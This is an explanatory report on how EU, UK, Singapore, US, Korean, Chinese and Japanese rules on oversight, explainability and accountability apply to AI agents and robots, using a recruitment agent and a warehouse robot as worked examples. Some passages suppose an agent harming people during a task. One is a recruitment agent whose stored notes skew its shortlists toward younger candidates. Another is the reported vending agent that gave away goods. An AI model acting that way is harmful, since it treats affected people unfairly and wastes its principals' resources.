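# Explainability, accountability and oversight requirements for AI agents and physical AI systems

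## What AI agents and physical AI systems are, and what regulators ask of them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as calling software tools, with limited human direction. A physical AI system senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. Regulators wrote most AI rules for simpler, static models, which produce an output for a person to use, such as a credit score or a translation, but do not take actions themselves or change after release. A person can review a static model's output before it has consequences, as when a loan officer reads a credit score and decides to disregard it. When an agent sends an email or a robot moves its arm, the consequences may come before anyone can review the action.

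EU law does not define AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says no definition is needed because the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and be built into many systems) already cover agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

### How an AI agent works

A chatbot answers and then waits, while an AI agent works in a loop, planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper by the developer of the Claude models, illustrates this with receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel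 charge for exceeding the nightly cap and the agent does not have that figure, it may take the unscripted step of asking whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

Each action in such a loop is a tool call. The model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the text the model reads before its next step. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around it), the tools, and the environment in which it runs. Most policy debate concerns the model, but changing any of the four parts can change what the agent does.

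The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, while autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own steps. Autonomy depends partly on human oversight, which can range from a person approving every action to a person only observing and perhaps auditing afterwards. An agent with complete freedom to plan but read-only access may be less dangerous than one that follows a strict script but can make payments.

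An employer might tell a recruitment agent to find ten good candidates for a vacancy by Friday, using an agent that a software vendor has built on another company's general-purpose model. The agent searches a professional networking site, reads profiles, messages people from an account in the employer's name, reads their replies, ranks those who answered and gives a shortlist to a human recruiter. It can also write to the employer's applicant database. If few people reply, it may reword the message or widen the search. The first edition of IMDA's framework listed hiring decisions among the areas where an agent's biased actions could lead to unfair outcomes. This might happen here without anyone noticing, because the agent may have passed over several hundred people by the time the recruiter sees ten names, and the recruiter's approval covers only the shortlist.

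### How a physical AI system works

A physical AI system also runs in a loop, but its loop includes the physical world. According to *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), sensors take measurements, software uses them to estimate the current state, a model predicts what candidate actions would do, the system selects one, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the consequences.

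Several of these loops run at once, at different speeds. Allocating tasks can take minutes or hours. The policy that produces a movement works in seconds, and motor commands are milliseconds apart. The quickest reactions, such as tightening a grip when an object starts to slip, may bypass the predictive model. A much slower loop feeds data from machines in use back into training.

Factories have used feedback control for decades, so the loop alone does not separate physical AI from ordinary automation. The Shanghai team treats the difference as one of degree. Classical control holds a process near a set point despite disturbances that engineers have modelled in advance. A physical AI system estimates the situation afresh, replans and recovers when the task or the surroundings change. Its mistakes are harder to take back than a simulator's, since nobody can reload a saved state after a chemical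 spill. (Many people use "embodied AI" as a synonym. The Shanghai team keeps the terms apart, because embodied AI includes simulated agents, and physical AI, in its usage, includes systems with no single body, such as adaptive traffic signals.)

One example of a physical AI system is a warehouse robot with a wheeled base and an arm. It lifts goods from shelves and packs them into crates in aisles that it shares with workers. The manufacturer sells it with an AI company's model inside, and an integrator sets it up for the warehouse operator. The robot decides which item to reach for, how to grasp it and what path to take around a person who has just stepped into the aisle.

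| | Static model that scores CVs | Recruitment agent | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | One output per CV | Dozens or hundreds of steps per vacancy, each depending on earlier results | A stream of task choices, with motor commands milliseconds apart |
| Reversibility | A person can discard the score before using it | Staff can correct a database entry but cannot unsend a message someone has read | Staff can put a misplaced box back; they cannot undo an injury |
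| Time to intervene | As long as the user takes to act on the score | Seconds or minutes between steps, if anyone is watching | Often a fraction of a second when a person is close |
| People affected who never chose to use it | The applicants whom the user assesses | Everyone whose profile the agent reads, including people who never applied | Anyone within reach, including visitors |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the little available evidence on how often agents take irreversible actions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are only partly reassuring, because they come from a single provider, Claude did the classifying, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore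 the previous version of a file. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. A recruitment agent's share of irreversible actions would presumably be much higher, since a large part of its job is sending messages to strangers.

The same research gives some indication of how long people have to intervene. In Anthropic's coding product, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. These findings predate the current models.

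### Four duties, and the texts that impose them

Rules on AI require four things that are easy to confuse. Transparency means making information about a system available to users, affected people or authorities. For example, the recruitment agent discloses in its first message to a candidate that an AI system wrote it. Explainability is the ability to say why a system produced an output or took an action, in terms a given person can use. If a candidate asks why she was not shortlisted, the employer can tell her that the agent excluded everyone without a forklift licence.

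Accountability requires an identified person or organisation to justify what the system does and bear the consequences. If excluding people without a licence turns out to be unlawful discrimination, the employer has to defend the decision and may have to pay compensation. Human oversight means that people can understand, monitor, correct and stop a system while it is in use. A shift supervisor who sees the warehouse robot heading for a blocked aisle can stop it and send it another way.

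An organisation can meet one of these requirements and fail another. An employer might tell every candidate that it uses AI and still not know why the AI rejected any of them. A supervisor might have a working stop control but no authority from management to use it during a busy shift.

The duties also grow when a system acts. For a CV-scoring model, an explanation covers one score, and a person can provide oversight by checking that score. For the recruitment agent, the reason a candidate is missing may be a search term used forty steps earlier. IMDA accepts that existing principles such as transparency and accountability still apply to agents, but says organisations must translate them into practice. It adds that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and instead recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible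 actions.

The force of such a recommendation depends on the kind of text it appears in. Binding law, such as the AI Act, creates duties that an authority or court can enforce. Authorities can fine companies that break the Act or order a system off the market. Most of the Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on a system's intended use or its role in a regulated product.

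Regulator guidance explains how an authority interprets the law, or what it considers good practice where no specific law exists. IMDA's framework is guidance of this kind. Ignoring it does not in itself break the law, but a customer can make it binding on a company by writing it into a contract. Japan has similar guidance, and two ministries published version 1.2 of their AI Guidelines for Business in March 2026 (Kitahama Partners, *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)*, 2026). According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), the guidelines cover both AI agents and physical AI, and call for mechanisms that bring in human judgment and for "least-privilege" settings, which give a system only the access it needs. Guidance can also accompany a binding law, as the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do, but a court may interpret the Act differently.

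Technical standards set out how engineers and other specialists have agreed to build, test or document something. Companies can generally choose whether to follow them. In the EU, once the Commission has officially referenced a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Standards often leave details open, however. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that the technical standard for accuracy under the AI Act offers general metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system counts as accurate enough to sell. It also finds that existing standards do not yet adequately reflect the characteristics of agents. The provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, must therefore make much of the judgment itself.

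### Three assumptions behind the EU AI Act

Gardhouse and colleagues agree with the Commission that the Act applies to most agents, but they question how well it fits them. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a meaningful boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides among clear roles. These assumptions are workable for a static model, but each is harder to maintain when a system takes actions.

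The boundary is a problem because an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings as much as on the product that the provider assessed. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending business. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO". When the same system was installed at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote, and the stakes were trivial, but much of what had changed was the setting and the people talking to the agent. The recruitment agent's boundary likewise moves whenever the employer connects another tool. If the employer gives it access to candidates' social media accounts, it becomes a different system for those candidates, even though the model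 is the same.

The assumption holds better for the warehouse robot, at least in part. Hardware fixes its reach, maximum load and top speed, and an assessor can measure all of them before sale. But hardware doesn't fix what the robot handles or who walks past it. The Shanghai team notes that the same control policy may perform very differently on arms of different precision or in workshops with different lighting, and that sealed containers and deformable materials require different contact control. Switching from cardboard boxes to soft bags therefore changes the robot's task even if its software stays the same.

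Stable risk is the most debatable of the three assumptions, because the Act's drafters clearly considered change. They defined an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and they required high-risk systems to have continuous risk management and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Gardhouse and colleagues reply that companies can generally meet the updating duties with periodic reports, which may soon be out of date. They make the same point about the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers (organisations using a system under their own authority) must carry out before they start using the system.

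That seems right for agents with memory. If the recruitment agent stores a note that short, informal messages get more replies, and those replies come mostly from younger people, its shortlists could skew young within a few months, even though neither the vendor nor the employer has changed anything. The warehouse robot's behaviour can also shift as its joints wear or as the manufacturer retrains the model on data from other sites. The Act's main weakness here is that it may not require reassessment often enough to catch a change that builds up between reviews.

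The Act divides duties among the provider of the general-purpose model, the provider of the system and the deployer. Each depends on knowledge that the others hold. The model's provider cannot foresee every tool that someone will attach to it, and the employer using the recruitment agent knows its vacancies well but knows very little about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", and the hardest part concerns companies outside the three roles. Third parties often make or maintain the tools that agents use, and the Act relies mainly on contracts to secure their cooperation. For example, the ranking on the networking site that the recruitment agent searches may determine which candidates the agent finds, but supplying search results to an agent does not by itself make the site a provider or a deployer.

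Many parties also contribute to a robot, though manufacturers and their component suppliers have more experience dividing responsibility for a machine. The Shanghai team points out that sensor calibration, fixture design and safety interlocks all affect whether a robot completes its task. Different companies may be in charge of each. If the warehouse robot strikes a worker, the camera supplier, the AI company, the integrator and the warehouse operator may each be able to explain only part of what happened.

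## Finding the rules that apply to a software agent

In the EU, the duties that apply to a software agent depend mostly on what its provider sells it for, and much less on how far it can act by itself. A reader can find those duties by answering five questions in order. Is the agent an AI system? What is its intended purpose? Is that purpose in Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses? If so, does an exemption apply? Do separate duties apply to the general-purpose model inside the agent?

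The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the most detailed help with the first four questions. The guidelines are not binding and still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still presented them as a draft in September. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, so some of the wording below is likely to change.

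### Is it an AI system, and what is it for?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, including decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that reads profiles, chooses whom to contact and sends messages clearly fits this definition. A script that forwards every email containing the word "invoice" probably does not, even if its seller calls it an agent, because it follows a fixed rule and infers nothing.

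The European Commission also concludes, by looking at an agent's parts, that agents come under the Act's rules for both AI systems and models rather than forming a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it becomes an AI system once it has an interface, which the Act treats as a component of a system. The Commission says "typically" because people use the word "agent" for quite different things.

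Some of those rules apply whatever the agent is for, but the heavier duties depend on its intended purpose. Since February 2025, the Act has banned harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission notes that developers may have to build safeguards into an agent to avoid breaching these bans. Since August 2026, disclosure rules have also applied to agents that deal with people or generate content.

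The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. This is easy to establish for the recruitment agent, which its vendor sells to find and rank candidates, but much harder for a general office agent that can book travel, write code or sort CVs, depending on what the user types. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk, since users could use them for any purpose.

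Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system then counts as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. A vendor would presumably fail this test if its terms forbid using its agent for hiring but its demonstration video shows the agent sorting CVs.

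A reasonable legal objection is that the draft uses foreseeability to help decide a system's intended purpose, so a provider's silence can count as intention. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, and a court might find that the draft stretches the definition of intended purpose. Without some rule of this kind, however, the providers of the most flexible agents could avoid the high-risk category just by describing their products vaguely.

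Even a well-written exclusion may not work as well for an agent as for a chatbot. Someone who pastes a CV into a chatbot and asks for a score has chosen a high-risk use, but an agent may start one that the user didn't choose. For example, an agent told to clear an inbox containing forty job applications might rank them and draft replies. The draft's test depends on how the provider describes and promotes the system, so it gives little guidance on uses that arise during a task. A provider that wants its exclusion to hold would be wise to add a technical block.

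An employer that ignores the exclusion risks taking on the provider's obligations, because Article 25 of the Act imposes them on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when that happens.

### Does Annex III list the purpose?

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its purpose matches a specific use listed under one of these areas. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission reviews it every year and can add to it by delegated act.

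The employment entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In the draft's chapter on Annex III, the European Commission reads "recruitment" broadly, so that it starts when an employer identifies potential candidates in a database, before anyone has applied. One of the draft's examples is a tool that searches social media, professional sites and job boards against a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. The Commission classifies this tool, which is very close to the recruitment agent, as high-risk and finds that no exemption applies.

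The recruiter's approval of the final ten names does not affect whether Annex III covers the system because, in the Commission's view, human involvement cannot change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a provider cannot take a system out of that category by adding it. The system also doesn't have to decide who gets the job to be covered, as long as it appreciably influences the process, for example by drawing up a shortlist.

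The recruitment agent and a static model that scores CVs get the same answer to this question. The classification covers the scoring in both, but for the agent it also covers the search terms and probably the choice of whom to message, since these determine who hears about the vacancy. The Commission applies similar reasoning to targeted job advertisements, which it considers high-risk when they meaningfully condition access to jobs, even if they involve no profiling.

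The rules also depend on who uses the tool. A system that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the results only to that person falls outside the employment entry, because the candidate controls it and it operates outside the employer's selection process. An agent working for an employer can therefore face very different duties from one working for an applicant, even if both use the same model and nearly the same tools.

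### Does an exemption apply?

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system that Annex III would otherwise cover if the system does one of four limited things. The draft includes examples of each:

- **A narrow procedural task.** A tool schedules interviews around people's calendars, or checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register.
- **Improving the result of completed human work.** A tool flags contradictions in a finished document without changing its conclusion.
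- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A tool audits anonymised hiring records for signs of bias after the recruiters have decided.
- **A preparatory task.** A tool gives an official the legal provisions relevant to a decision but does not analyse the case.

The Commission says providers must read these conditions narrowly. Sorting documents by type is procedural, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is not, because that requires a value judgment. General background information can be preparatory, but a recommendation about a particular person cannot.

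A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The recruitment agent does profile people whenever it ranks those who reply, because it is predicting who would do well in the job, so its vendor could not use the exemption even if one of the four conditions seemed to fit.

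A provider that claims the exemption assesses its own system. It must write down its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. An authority can ask for the assessment and overrule it, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules. The Commission encourages deployers to look up the register entry before buying. Exempt systems are still subject to other laws, including data protection law.

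### What if the system consists of several agents?

Many agent products divide a job among several smaller agents. The vendor of the recruitment agent might use one to search, another to write messages, a third to rank replies and a fourth to schedule interviews. The interview scheduler would be exempt if it were assessed separately. If only the ranking agent counted as high-risk, the vendor could confine most of its compliance work to a small part of the product.

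The European Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. It expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons welcomed this as closing off "artificial segmentation". The clarification is probably the draft's most useful one for agents, because dividing the work among systems is often a sensible engineering choice, and a provider could easily have argued that the division had legal consequences.

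The draft is less clear about when an agent linked to others can keep the exemption. One paragraph treats linked agents as high-risk only as long as they serve a high-risk purpose together, and another preserves the exemption for functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the decision. But a later paragraph could be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system, whatever the system is for. An employer that buys a scheduling agent separately and starts it after the recruiter has chosen whom to interview could keep it out of the high-risk category under the narrower reading. Under the wider reading, the agent might lose the exemption just because it is connected to the other agents. The narrower reading fits the rest of the draft better, and the final version should settle which one applies.

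### Does the underlying model carry its own duties?

The fifth question concerns a different company, the model's developer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. So whatever the agent is for, the developer must document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need. Developers have stricter duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale.

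The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models address the ability to act more directly than its other rules do. The European Commission says a model's level of autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. The developer of such a model must then account for autonomous capabilities and agentic use in its risk management. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how. Following a harmonised standard would give developers a presumption of compliance, whereas following the code does not. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for these models.

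The model developer's duties do not pass to the recruitment agent's vendor or to the employer. The vendor is still the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is still its deployer. The vendor gains a right to documentation, which it will need to assess its own product.

Who supervises an AI system also depends on who developed its model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise the rest. The recruitment agent runs on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise it. If the model's developer launched its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would normally supervise that product, while national authorities would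 still supervise the employers that used it.

### When the duties start

Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the high-risk rules. For Annex III systems, including the recruitment agent, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Machinery now follows a separate route. The legislators cited late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out.

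Systems already on the market get further relief. If the vendor launches the recruitment agent before the high-risk rules start to apply, those rules will bind the vendor only once it significantly changes the agent's design. According to the regulation's recitals, the date of the first unit counts for all later units of the same type and model. This works well for machines, whose type and model are clearly defined, but agent vendors may change the underlying model several times a year and add new tools in between. Much will therefore depend on how authorities interpret "significant". If a new model counts as a significant change, the relief will be short. If it does not, an agent launched in 2027 could still be outside the high-risk rules in 2030 with very little of its original software left. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes.

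From December 2027, some deployers will also need a fundamental rights impact assessment. A public hospital that used the recruitment agent would probably have to carry one out, while an ordinary private employer would not. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, and that deployers must use the template once it is final.

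As of December 2026, the recruitment agent's most important classification has been made in principle but has few immediate consequences. The bans and disclosure rules already apply, but the duties on risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy do not apply for another year.

### Do the existing definitions suffice?

There are good reasons to leave the definitions as they are. They describe what a system does, not how engineers build it, so a system does not fall outside them just because its design is new. A separate category would need a definition of "agent", a word the Commission finds people use inconsistently, and vendors would have an incentive to design or label their products to avoid it. The purpose test also treats the people affected equally, since a candidate has the same interest in a fair process whether a scoring model or an agent rejects her.

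Critics can answer that a test based on purpose overlooks what an agent has the power to do. An agent that manages a company's supplier accounts can make payments, delete records and sign up for services, and a mistake could ruin a small business. None of this is in Annex III, so the agent is not high-risk, while a simple tool that ranks applicants for a summer job is. The Act's drafters chose the list mainly to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, which explains the result, but the list is a poor guide to the damage software can do once it has its own accounts and permissions.

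Classification is also difficult because the provider must do it before putting the system on the market, whereas a general agent receives its actual task from a user afterwards. The draft's rule on broadly marketed systems is meant to address this by pressing the provider to decide in advance which uses it will support. The rule does not make it possible to predict what the agent will do with a vague instruction.

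Regulation 2026/1744 contains a small sign that the legislators also saw agents as different. It adds a list of codes for the technologies a notified body is competent to assess, and the list includes "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". This will have limited practical effect on software agents, because within Annex III only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. The recruitment agent's vendor will therefore check its own compliance.

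On balance, the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover agents, and the main gap is in the list of high-risk uses. The Commission could narrow this gap by adding entries to Annex III, but each would still describe a use rather than a degree of autonomy or a set of permissions. For powerful agents outside the list, the Act has to rely mainly on the model developer's duties. This may eventually change, as Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together outside interests, discussed agents in November as a possible subject for its advice.

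### Guidance written for agents: Singapore

Singapore's IMDA published a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 and has since revised it. The framework is voluntary and has four dimensions, each of which the employer in the recruitment example could apply directly.

Organisations should assess and limit risks before they deploy an agent. For example, the employer might let the agent read the applicant database but not delete from it. Organisations should also make people meaningfully accountable, including by deciding who approves which actions. They should use technical controls throughout the agent's life, from testing before launch to monitoring afterwards. They should help end users act responsibly, for example by telling recruiters what the agent can access and training them to notice its errors.

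The supplier-payment agent would get close attention under IMDA's framework because of its action-space, but it gets little under the EU's AI Act because of its purpose. A candidate harmed by a badly controlled agent in Singapore, though, must rely on the country's general law. The framework is the better guide to running an agent safely, while the AI Act will give the candidate more protection once its high-risk rules apply.

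### Existing law applied to agents: the United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute. In a joint statement of 30 October 2026, UK regulators applied existing law to agents. Under that approach, binding rules already apply to the recruitment agent. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program screens the candidates, and data protection law governs how the agent collects and uses people's profiles.

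Human involvement matters more under UK law than in EU classification. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. People must be given information about such a decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. If an agent shortlists ten applicants and a recruiter chooses among them, the employer can argue that a human was meaningfully involved in the decisions about those ten, but the argument is weaker for the applicants the agent passed over.

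The data protection regulator plans a code of practice that should help with questions like this one. Until it is in force, employers have to decide for themselves how general terms such as "meaningful" apply to agents. The UK approach has the advantage that its duties apply now, a year before the EU's high-risk rules, but the disadvantage that nobody has to assess the agent as a product before selling it.

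### Mixed and developing regimes

In the United States, federal work on agents has focused mainly on standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on AI agents, including their security and identity, whose results are voluntary. Binding rules on hiring come from general discrimination law and from the states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to tell people that they use AI in recruitment. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. From January 2027, its privacy rules will add duties for larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer recruiting in several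 states may therefore need to analyze the same agent separately for each state.

South Korea's rules are the closest to the EU's. Under its AI Basic Act, operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that evaluate people for jobs, must manage risks, provide explanations and arrange human supervision. The act has applied since 22 January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

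China regulates AI largely by type of service. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They would cover an agent sold to the public, but not one that an employer built only for internal use. The Personal Information Protection Law covers both kinds of agent. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse such a decision if it was made by automated means alone.

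Japan relies on guidance. Under its 2025 AI Promotion Act, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act has no penalties. The practical advice is in the ministries' AI Guidelines for Business.

The table sets out the position in early December 2026 for the companies behind a recruitment agent.

| Jurisdiction and text | Who is bound | To what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
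| EU: AI Act, bans | Providers and deployers of any agent | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| EU: AI Act, model duties | Developers of general-purpose models | Documentation; risk management for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| EU: AI Act, disclosure | Providers and deployers, depending on the duty | Telling people about AI interaction and certain AI content | 2 August 2026 |
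| EU: AI Act, Annex III | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The full high-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| Singapore: agentic AI framework | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Good practice in four dimensions | January 2026, since revised |
| UK: equality and data protection law | Employers, and others that handle candidates' data | No discrimination; lawful data use; safeguards for automated decisions | Already in force; code planned |
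| US: NIST agent standards work | Nobody | Voluntary standards | Under development since February 2026 |
| Illinois: amended Human Rights Act | Employers | No discriminatory effect; notice of AI use | 1 January 2026 |
| California: employment regulations | Employers | Discrimination rules for automated decision systems | 1 October 2025 |
| California: privacy regulations | Larger businesses that automate significant decisions | Notices and rights for the people affected | 1 January 2027 |
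| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Operators of high-impact AI | Risk management, explanation, human supervision | 22 January 2026; fines held back for at least a year |
| China: generative AI measures | Companies offering services to the public | Content, data and user-protection duties | 15 August 2023 |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Companies that handle personal data | Fair, transparent automated decisions; explanation and refusal | 1 November 2021 |
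| Japan: AI Promotion Act and business guidelines | Businesses, with no penalties | Cooperation with policy; voluntary good practice | 2025; guidelines updated March 2026 |

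## Finding the rules that apply to a robot, vehicle or other machine

Finding the rules for a machine starts with the product law that covers it, whereas for a software agent it starts with the purpose for which the provider sells it. The EU had safety laws for machinery, medical devices and vehicles long before these products contained AI, and the AI Act builds on those laws. A warehouse robot, a surgical robot and a driverless car may run similar software but still come under three different laws, each with its own approval procedure.

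Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI in such products is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a product meets the second condition even if the law lets its manufacturer avoid the outside assessment by following harmonised standards.

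AI can be a safety component because of its purpose, as when a vision system detects a person near a robot and stops the arm. A static model can qualify too. The Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt someone, and a system that does this may only warn a technician.

AI can also be a safety component because its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission gives the example of AI whose sole purpose is to make a gas appliance burn fuel efficiently. That AI is a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire. In July 2026, the legislators kept this rule and specified that AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

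### What counts as a machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most powered equipment with moving parts that has a specific application, including machines that lack only the software for that application. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rules by delivering a robot first and loading its AI later. Every machine that a manufacturer puts on the market from that date must comply, even if identical ones went on sale earlier. This is stricter than the AI Act's high-risk rules, which give relief to later units of an existing model.

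The regulation excludes road vehicles, ships, trains and most aircraft, because other laws cover them. It also excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police use. A robot designed specially for the police is therefore excluded, but a general-purpose robot dog that a police force buys is probably covered.

### How machinery left the main part of the AI Act

The AI Act would originally have applied in full to high-risk AI in machines. The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744 changed this in July 2026, and the change works as follows:

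1. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, very little of the Act applies, and the EU has to build AI requirements into the product law.
2. The legislators deleted machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B.
3. For high-risk AI in a Section B product, the amended Act leaves in force only Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and set transitional rules. Some provisions on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, can also apply.
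4. The Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains its health and safety requirements. They must reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, and must apply by 2 August 2028.
5. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow the harmonised standards written for the AI Act and receive a presumption of conformity.

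Chapter III, Section 2 contains the main requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 covers quality management, and Article 19 covers keeping logs. Article 72 requires monitoring after sale, and Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents.

The deadline for AI in machinery is the same as for AI in Section A products, 2 August 2028, but the mechanism is weaker. The Act's requirements for Section A products will start to apply on that date without further legislation. The requirements for machinery will exist only if the Commission writes them and neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within two months, or four if either asks for more time. The legislators wanted to avoid a legal gap but provided no fallback in case the Commission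 is late.

The interim presumption is not much help yet either. It lets manufacturers use AI Act standards to prove that they meet certain requirements, but the Commission has not yet written those requirements, and most of the standards are late.

It is also unclear how closely the new requirements will follow the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that this will depend on the precise content of the Commission's acts. The UK government expects that the Commission may leave out AI Act requirements where the Machinery Regulation already deals with the risk, according to its memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

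Machinery and aviation are both in Section B, but machinery still has the firmer guarantee. The Commission must ensure a level of protection for machinery that is consistent with the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

Moving the requirements into machinery law will also extend them to Northern Ireland, where the AI Act itself may never apply. The Machinery Regulation applies there under the post-Brexit arrangements, but the UK has not agreed that the AI Act should.

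### The duties that did not move

Article 26 of the AI Act, which places duties on deployers, is not among the provisions that still apply to Section B products or on the list that the Commission must reflect. Under Article 26, the warehouse operator would have had to assign competent people to oversee the robot's safety AI, keep its logs and tell workers before introducing it. The Machinery Regulation does little to fill this gap, because it regulates the companies that make, import and sell machines rather than those that use them. Employers must still assess risks and train staff under EU workplace safety law, but those duties are general and not specific to AI.

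Article 50, on disclosure, no longer applies to a machine's high-risk safety AI either. This usually matters little, since a system that detects people does not talk to them. Article 50 still applies to a robot's voice assistant if the assistant is a separate system with no effect on safety. But if a robot uses one AI system both to hold conversations and to move safely around people, a literal reading of the amended Act would exempt that whole system from the disclosure duty and from the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The legislators probably did not intend this, and a court might well avoid such a reading.

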